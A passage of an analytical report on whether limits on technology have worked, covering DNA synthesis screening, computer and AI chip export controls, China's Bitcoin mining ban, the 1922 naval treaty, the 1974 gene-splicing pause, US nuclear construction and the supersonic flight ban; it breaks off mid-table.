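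Industry support for mandatory screening is unusually strong. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 letter calling for it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial interest in such a law, because competitors that don't screen avoid the cost. DuPont similarly preferred an international limit on CFCs to an American one that didn't bind its European rivals.

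### How much of the market screens?

Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA and judges that too few of them screen, but it does not give the share that do. Even if screening by the largest companies covers most ordinary orders, it may offer limited protection, because someone trying to avoid screening would look for a supplier that does not screen.

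IFP describes DNA synthesis as a chokepoint, a stage of production that few actors control and all users depend on. Advanced chips may be a similar chokepoint for AI. About 70% of the companies that supply gene-length DNA are in the United States, China or the EU, so a few governments could regulate most of them. But 200 companies are a lot to supervise, and up to five times as many make oligos, which are short strands of DNA.

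American purchasing rules can influence companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of world purchases at 30 to 40%, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, cites estimates that federally funded institutions make up about three quarters of American customers. If those institutions buy in proportion to their numbers, the new policy will directly cover about a quarter of world purchases. Suppliers may then find it simpler to screen all their customers. IFP spoke to one German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. This is direct evidence that the 2024 framework changed behaviour, but it comes from a single company.

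### What did independent tests find?

A company that screens may still miss a dangerous order, so coverage alone is a poor measure of protection. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed or received written answers from 18 organisations and found that the quality of screening varied. Their sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because they had contacted 56 organisations, and 15 of the 18 that answered were consortium members or the consortium itself.

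In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt asked 38 companies, 12 of them consortium members, for DNA that the researchers considered a biosecurity risk, and 36 were willing to supply it. The consortium called the study misleading, arguing that the customer was legitimate and that its members had screened correctly. This objection matters because a supplier should treat a known research institution differently from a stranger. The study therefore shows a weakness in the system but does not measure how often a criminal would succeed.

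IFP reports that several unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion, that screening across the industry could not reliably stop a determined buyer. IFP's authors helped with one of them, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, which Sentinel Bio supported. The researchers had good security reasons not to publish, but outsiders cannot check the methods or calculate a failure rate.

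In a study published in Science in October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft and two synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and IDT, tested whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Some of the software missed many of them. Epstein and colleagues report that the software flagged 97% after the team helped develop a patch.

The study tested software, so it cannot show how many companies use the software well or check their customers. Some of the missed designs may not have been dangerous, since similar redesigns of a few harmless proteins did not reliably keep their function in laboratory experiments. But AI has improved since then. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that many current screening systems may be inadequate against AI agents without further patches. They also think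 that screening only gene-length DNA is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Mail-order screening works because a company sees each sequence before making it. A desktop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so the machine's manufacturer may never see the sequences. If laboratories switch to these machines, a rule that covers mail-order companies could lose much of its effect even if every company obeys it.

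The 2024 framework covered the sale of desktop synthesisers. The 2026 policy also covers their use, by requiring new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify.

Desktop machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out this gap to Science, according to Wang. Exempting old cars delayed the benefit of emission standards in the same way. The number of desktop machines is still small, so a rule now would cover most of the machines that laboratories will eventually own. IFP expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences. Yet in November 2026 Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody who worked full-time on securing them.

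### Has screening limited access?

Screening has probably made dangerous DNA harder to buy from the companies that do it well, but nobody has measured how much it has reduced access overall. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. That could be because screening stopped every attempt, because nobody tried, or because would-be attackers failed at a later step. Refused orders leave no public trace, unlike illegal CFC production, which scientists could detect in the air. Even a full count of refusals would not show whether those customers obtained the DNA elsewhere.

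IFP therefore relies on a model, which follows a buyer who may give up, face arrest or try another supplier after each refusal. A simplified version gives the buyer's chance of success as

$$P = \frac{1 - ce}{1 - ce(1 - q)}$$

Here *c* is coverage, the share of suppliers that screen, *e* is the share of dangerous orders they catch, and *q* is the chance that a refusal ends the buyer's efforts. Suppose *e* is 90% and *q* is 50%. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the buyer's chance of success only from 95% to 90%. Raising it from 80% to 90% lowers the chance from 44% to 32%. In IFP's full model, too, patchy coverage brings little benefit and gains are rapid above 50% to 60%, so IFP wants at least 80% of companies to screen.

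The model helps explain why a voluntary system with many good members may still give little protection. But no one has measured *q*, and estimates of *c* and *e* are poor. The benefit also shrinks if buyers know which suppliers screen. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, but the 2026 policy requires the government to publish one, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

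IFP supports its case with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. Car thefts are common enough for police records to show such a change, but attempts to buy DNA for a weapon are too rare and secret for a similar comparison. For the same reason, a British estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent relies on an assumption about how much screening reduces the risk of a pandemic.

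Some experts doubt that screening could have a large effect. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that screening requirements are mostly for show, since research institutions already oversee dangerous work. Others stress that building a working pathogen takes skills that buying the DNA does not provide. Gronvall supports screening but sees it as one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

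Repeated tests could at least measure whether suppliers are getting better at refusing dangerous orders. The 2026 policy assigns NIST to test both screening systems and suppliers. If NIST receives the money and uses comparable tests each year, the results could be the first to show whether the trend in access to dangerous DNA has changed.

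## What happened when governments tried to limit computing?

Computing power is easier to measure than access to dangerous DNA, and governments have tried to limit it directly. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which uses many specialised computers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

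### Export limits on fast computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited computer sales to the Soviet bloc. By the 1990s the main aim was to keep fast computers away from weapons programmes in countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan. This became more pressing as simulations replaced nuclear tests. In 1998 the US Department of Energy concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme the most, particularly if all testing stopped.

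US export rules rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by the agency now called the Government Accountability Office, explains that this figure measures a machine's raw speed, not its performance on a particular job. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above a limit, and from 1996 that limit depended on which of four tiers the buyer's country was in. Sales to the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. China and Russia were in the third tier. Sales to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically forbidden.

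The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003). The last column converts each increase into years of progress, assuming ordinary processors double in speed every two years.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Years of progress added |
|---|---|---|
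| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 5.9 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.4 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.6 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.4 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.0 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.2 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.3 |

The government had little choice but to raise the limit. Most new desktop computers in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. If the 1992 limit had still applied, exporters would have needed a licence to sell almost any office computer to China.

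But the limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, while ordinary processors took about twenty years to improve that much. The extra increase came partly from a political decision to relax controls after the Cold War, and partly from machines that combined many processors.

### How soon does a fixed limit fall?

Suppose an ordinary processor runs at speed *P* and its speed doubles every *D* years. If a computer with *n* such processors is *n* times as fast, it reaches a limit *L* after

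$$t = D \log_2 \frac{L}{nP}$$

years. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Taking 3,500 as the starting point and two years as the doubling time gives these results:

| Limit (MTOPS) | One processor | Eight processors | 32 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 6.0 years | Already there | Already there |
| 85,000 | 9.2 years | 3.2 years | Already there |
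| 190,000 | 11.5 years | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |

If the doubling time were 18 months, each wait would be a quarter shorter. Linking processors has a larger effect, because each doubling of their number shortens the wait by a full doubling time.

Officials set the limits just above the speed of the machines companies expected to sell in quantity, so the limits could restrict only a small number of unusual computers. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The increase to 190,000 was meant to allow for servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The number of computer export licences had already fallen from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

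Older computers remained militarily useful after faster ones appeared. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US military's computing needs. Defence officials told the auditors that they had based the export limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what a buyer could do with the machines.

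### Did the computer limits achieve anything?

Export limits on computers had some effect in the mid-1990s. In 1998 GAO found that American companies dominated the world market and that Japan, Germany and Britain, where their main competitors were based, had similar controls. China could not easily buy a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from an unrestricted foreign supplier. Some machines reached forbidden buyers anyway. An IBM subsidiary admitted illegally exporting 17 computers that went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid an $8.5 million fine.

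The bigger weakness was that buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A university in South Carolina and a research centre in India, a country the rules were meant to restrict, had both built clusters.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored the time spent fetching data from memory or moving it between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A better measure would not have solved the problem of clusters, though, because each part of a cluster could still be below the limit.

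Still, a cluster was not a full substitute for a supercomputer. It was harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that it did not match the capabilities of a single fast machine. This was one reason GAO criticised the government for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. Relying on information from industry, officials had named ten companies that would sell 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002, but by May only one was making them. Even a limit that buyers could partly evade might have delayed a weapons laboratory and made its work harder, and the government gave up that benefit before the market made it necessary.

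In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the new limit exempted 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, raised the limit again in 2011.

The controls never applied to computers that Americans bought at home, and the world's fastest machines kept improving rapidly. It is much less clear whether the controls slowed any foreign weapons programme. Congress required the government to assess the military effects each time it raised the limit, but GAO repeatedly found that the government had not done this properly. Officials also could not easily check how buyers used the machines. By January 2002, more than 700 inspections were overdue in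 China, where the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers called miners compete to add each new batch of payments to a shared record by guessing numbers, and the winner receives new coins. The network's total computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses all miners make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

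In the spring of 2021, China's government announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and local authorities shut mines down in June. Fortune (2021) reported that 26 large sites closed in Sichuan province and that over 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week.

The world's hashrate had reached a little under 200 EH/s before the ban. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). That figure exaggerates the fall, because daily estimates depend on how often miners happen to guess correctly. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) put the drop for June at 38%, roughly China's earlier share of the total.

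By 21 December the hashrate was back to 194 EH/s, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. The ban had caused a one-time drop that delayed growth by about seven months. The hashrate then quadrupled to more than 1,000 EH/s by late 2025, before falling as miners turned to AI (*Bitcoin mining capitulation*, 2026).

Mining moved abroad quickly. The table gives each country's share of the world's hashrate, in percent.

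| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| Iran | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The American bitcoin hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, an unusually well-measured case of leakage after China banned bitcoin mining. But the ban did not cause all of the shift. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share quadrupled.

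Cryptocurrency miners were used to moving because many had shipped their machines every year from Xinjiang, where they used mainly coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during 2020.

The way Bitcoin pays miners also encouraged those in other countries to replace the lost capacity. The network issues new coins on a nearly fixed schedule, however many computers take part. Once it had adjusted to the loss of the Chinese machines, fewer machines shared the same number of coins, so the ban made mining more profitable outside China.

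China's reported share of zero in July and August was probably wrong. The figure came from location data from a few mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and miners can hide their location by routing traffic through another country. In September the data showed 30 EH/s in China. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many had kept mining in secret and disguised their location. The data also show substantial mining in Ireland and Germany that nobody has found there.

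China's ban on Bitcoin mining cut the country's share of mining by more than half, which partly achieved a domestic aim, but it reduced the worldwide total only briefly. The ban may also have increased the harm from each unit of computing, because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower and some moved to Kazakhstan, which relies on coal. Research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests that Bitcoin's environmental footprint got worse. Kazakhstan's share later fell too, after the country suffered power shortages, raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones.

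### Limits on AI chips for China

The American chip controls of October 2022 were broader than the old computer limits. They covered chips for training and running AI models, as well as the tools and expertise China would need to make its own. The Netherlands and Japan, which produce much of the world's chipmaking equipment, added restrictions in 2023.

At first, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a limit on calculation speed and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The American company Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded with the A800 for Chinese customers, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

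In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test and adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, with a lower limit for small, dense chips that buyers could combine.

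Even this limit covered a consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company sold a slightly slower version in China. For data centres it designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at calculation, but the limit had again left room to improve another measure of performance. The H20 could read data from its memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a model is generating text.

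The controls have since changed many times:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Data-exchange test replaced by TPP and a density test |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule creates a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, with sales allowed again that summer |
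| May 2025 | Government announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
| May 2026 | Government confirms that foreign units of Chinese companies need licences |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries |

The old computer limit had risen nearly every time ordinary machines approached it. But the main chip limit stayed at 4,800 TPP while Nvidia's best products improved several times over, so the gap widened between the chips China could freely buy and the best available. The January 2026 decision narrowed the gap for buyers with a licence, who could get the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100.

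The scope of the rules was not always clear. On 31 May 2026 the government stated that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it operates. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that such companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for about 18 months, and that officials disputed whether the loophole had existed.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. Bitcoin miners had to move their machines abroad, but AI companies can train models on distant chips over the internet. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China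 or owned from there. The rule counts linked data centres together, which should make it harder to avoid the limit by spreading work across several sites. This avoids one weakness of the MTOPS limits, which rated each computer on its own.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts many American-owned operations. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end the service, so it is too early to measure the effect on computing power. But AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out.

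### How much computing power does China have?

In a study published in 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues counted about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. The count covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and relied on public information, so it may have missed more in China, where companies have reasons to keep purchases quiet.

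The gap in chip production appears to be wider. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, used a higher estimate of Huawei's output but still calculated that its chips would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025. He predicted that this share would fall to about 2% in 2027 as Nvidia improved faster.

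These figures do not measure how much computing power China has lost because of the controls. Even without them, the United States would probably have had more computing power than China, because its cloud companies were larger and spent more. In 2025 Chinese regulators also told companies to avoid some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, so China's own policy caused part of the fall in sales.

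Restricted chips have also reached China in large numbers. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that these chips account for more than 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. If the estimate is right, anyone who counts only legal sales and Chinese production will greatly underestimate China's computing power and overestimate the effect of the controls.

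### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Supporters of the controls point out that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. They also point to the effect on manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers elsewhere use to print the finest circuits, and China cannot buy them, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has had to use older equipment. This makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce.

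Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the policy a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had a strong interest in this argument because it wanted to sell more chips in China. But the industry association SEMI also reported rapid growth in China's spending on chipmaking equipment, from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024.

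That increase is an imprecise measure of the policy's effect. Some of it was stockpiling by companies that feared tighter rules, and much of the equipment was for older types of chip that the controls did not cover. China had also been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips for years. Its main state investment fund for chips dates from 2014, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type, by the summer of 2022.

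Both sides could be right, because they are measuring different things. A ban on imports can reduce a country's total computing power while increasing demand for domestic chips, much as limits on CFCs increased research on substitutes. There is fairly strong evidence that the controls reduced China's total, since Huawei's output was too small to replace what Nvidia could have sold. The controls have probably also sped up Chinese chipmaking, but it is hard to tell by how much.

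The long-term result depends on whether faster domestic growth makes up for the initial loss. Suppose the controls cut China's computing power to a fraction *s* of what it would have been, and raise its yearly growth factor from *g* to *h*. China then catches up with its unrestricted path after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(h/g)}$$

years. If the controls cut computing power to 30% and raise growth from doubling each year to multiplying by 2.5, catching up takes a little over five years. If growth rises only to 2.1 times a year, it takes about 25.

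## Which limits collapsed, and which slowed more than intended?

The chip controls are one country's attempt to hold back another. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit each other's battleships, and the agreement lasted less than fifteen years. American nuclear power and the speed of airliners have gone much longer without growing, although regulators were trying to prevent nuclear accidents and aircraft noise rather than stop that growth.

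### The battleship treaty

Battleships grew quickly in the early twentieth century. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, displaced about 18,000 tons, and HMS Hood, completed in 1920, displaced more than 41,000. At that rate, the largest ships doubled in size about every 12 years. In 1921 Britain ordered four more ships of about 48,000 tons each, and the United States and Japan also had large building programmes.

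The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The reference publisher EBSCO gives these caps, and Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, gives the main ones for aircraft carriers:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
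| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, which was less than HMS Hood's displacement. The five countries also had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and new capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). That is nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons the caps allowed them to keep.

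The treaty included a ten-year pause in building battleships, which a later treaty extended to the end of 1936. Britain could build two new ships as an exception. After those two ships, neither Britain nor the United States started another battleship until 1937.

Some of this restraint would have happened anyway. Britain was deep in debt after the First World War, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had authorised in 1916. But if money had been the only problem, governments would probably have delayed their half-built ships, or finished a few. They seem unlikely to have scrapped so many at once without knowing that their rivals would do the same.

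The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty* says that this maximum also became the smallest cruiser any navy was willing to build, and that navies then competed to build them. The treaty shifted competition to cruisers, much as the 1963 test ban shifted nuclear tests underground, but its size limit also became the standard for what navies built.

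Some of the effort went into aircraft carriers. The treaty let countries convert unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the usual limit of 27,000. The United States converted Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and Kaga. In December 1941 Akagi and Kaga were among the six carriers that attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Navies would have developed carriers without the treaty, but the treaty gave them large, fast hulls for the ships that made battleships obsolete.

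### Why the naval limits ended

The caps set American, British and Japanese tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain and Japan welcomed the building holiday but objected to the ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the negotiations took ninety days. Japan accepted 60% of the American total partly because the treaty also restricted new naval bases in the western Pacific.

In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This closed the main gap in the rules, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted the new ratios. It also meant that Japan now had lower limits than the other two for most of its fleet, while nationalists and naval officers were gaining power there.

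Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty in two years. *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that Japan refused anything less than parity at a second London conference in 1935–36. France had also gone over its limit by then. It started another 35,000-ton battleship in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had made its own naval agreement with Germany.

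In 1938 Japan declined to give assurances that its new battleships were within the size limits the other powers still observed. The ships exceeded those limits, and Yamato, completed in 1941, displaced more than 60,000 tons. Japan built her sister ship behind screens of rope. Foreign governments could count battleships fairly easily, because each one occupied a large shipyard for years, but they had no right to enter the yards and measure the ships.

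The treaty therefore cut the number of battleships and stopped most new construction for about fifteen years, after which it resumed. If the size of the largest ships had kept doubling every 12 years, it would have reached roughly 140,000 tons by 1941. Docks, canals and budgets would probably have kept any country from building such a ship, so extending the old trend would greatly exaggerate the treaty's effect on ship size.

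### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another, and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, describes how one experiment by John Morrow and colleagues made scientists worry about cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes escaping from laboratories, but also attracted entrepreneurs.

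In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT, including James Watson and David Baltimore. In an open letter published in Science on 26 July, they asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA.

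Many scientists protested, but the pause "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody inspected laboratories, but only a few groups could do the work, they mostly knew each other, and they had been promised a conference to decide what came next.

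About 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They replaced the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into detailed guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

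The pause did not visibly slow the field's growth. Investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. Those dates do not rule out a delay of a few months. A longer delay is very unlikely, because the pause lasted only seven months and scientists could still plan their work and run most experiments during it.

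The graded rules had a clearer effect on how scientists worked. A Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria in 1978 had to take the experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. The Genentech team used chemically synthesised DNA, which avoided the strictest rules, and succeeded first. From 1978, the NIH relaxed the guidelines as scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

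The scientists who called the pause mostly got the time they asked for to write safety rules. The pause is weak evidence that researchers would accept a longer halt, because nobody asked them to give up the technology or to wait for an answer that might never come.

### Why American nuclear construction stopped

The US government wanted nuclear power to grow. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year.

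Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. They ordered none between 1978 and the 2000s, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 to 1978. Nuclear output responded much later because many earlier projects were still under construction. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that nuclear generation more than doubled by 1990 and stayed between 769 and 809 terawatt-hours a year from 2006 to 2025.

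Tighter regulation is a more plausible explanation for the collapse in reactor orders than the accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant, which people often blame. Courts and Congress had already strengthened environmental and safety reviews in the early 1970s. The accident, in which a reactor core partly melted, happened in March 1979, four years after orders collapsed.

Growth in electricity demand slowed at the same time, from about 7% a year in previous decades to a little over 2% a year from 1973 to 1983. A utility that had expected demand to nearly double in a decade saw it rise by only about 26%, and many of the reactors on order were no longer needed. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which nuclear safety rules cannot explain.

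Borrowing also became more expensive, which hurts nuclear plants in particular because utilities must spend most of the money before they can sell any electricity. Suppose a utility spends a construction budget *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at rate *i*. By the time the plant opens, it has cost

$$C\,\frac{e^{iT}-1}{iT}$$

With 6% interest and six years of construction, interest adds 20% to the budget. Doubling either the interest rate or the construction time raises this to 46%, and doubling both raises it to 124%. Part of a high interest rate only makes up for inflation, so the real burden is smaller. Regulatory delays and high interest rates therefore increased each other's effect on cost, and no calculation can divide the added cost neatly between them.

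Engineers' estimates of "overnight cost" leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night, so they are useful for seeing how much the construction itself changed. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* separates overnight costs from those that depend on time, and examines how regulation and management affected overnight costs.

The strongest evidence against regulation concerns reactors that were partly built when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke reports a finding by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus that reactors completed after the accident had median overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Regulators had ordered changes to plants already under construction, so builders had to redesign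 systems and redo finished work.

Those ratios probably overstate the effect of the accident. The reactors still unfinished in 1979 included the projects that had started later or were already in trouble, so they might have cost more even without the accident. Costs had also been rising since the 1960s, when the industry took on more orders than its suppliers and builders could handle.

Experience abroad shows that costs did not have to rise so much. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering and colleagues compared 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs rose much less in many of the other countries than in the United States, and fell in some. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, because countries also differed in how far they standardised designs and in who paid for the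 plants. France, for example, had a state-owned utility that could borrow cheaply and kept building through the slowdown in demand.

*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues that other supporters of nuclear power play down the role of regulation because they are uncomfortable with deregulation. The evidence on construction costs partly supports the institute's emphasis on regulation. Regulation probably explains much of why the surviving projects became so expensive, and the memory of those projects then discouraged new ones. Slower growth in demand and costly borrowing better explain the sudden fall in orders in 1974–75.

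Gas later became a strong competitor to nuclear power. Kemp and Van Doren (2022), of the free-market Cato Institute, found that private investors would prefer a nuclear plant to a gas plant only if gas prices were high and a carbon tax averaged at least $70 a tonne over 30 years. That comparison includes the cost of complying with safety rules, so it cannot show what nuclear power would cost without those rules.

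The halt in reactor construction was largely confined to the United States. China's nuclear generation grew from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 488 terawatt-hours in 2025. American regulators strongly influenced how many reactors their own country built but had little influence on construction in other countries.

### Airliners stopped getting faster before the ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a thunder-like boom. American test flights over cities in the 1960s broke windows and produced thousands of complaints. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that took effect on 27 April 1973 prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special permission. Anyone seeking permission had to show that the flight was environmentally acceptable (Environmental Law Reporter,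 *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation*, 1973).

Airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s, so the ban looks like a striking case of a rule that stopped a trend. The dates do not fit. These figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980):

| Aircraft | Introduced | Seats | Cruising speed (mph) | Seat-miles per hour |
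|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | 12 | 115 | 1,380 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 180 | 3,780 |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1948 | 58 | 300 | 17,400 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 122 | 525 | 64,050 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 405 | 575 | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 | 117,000 |

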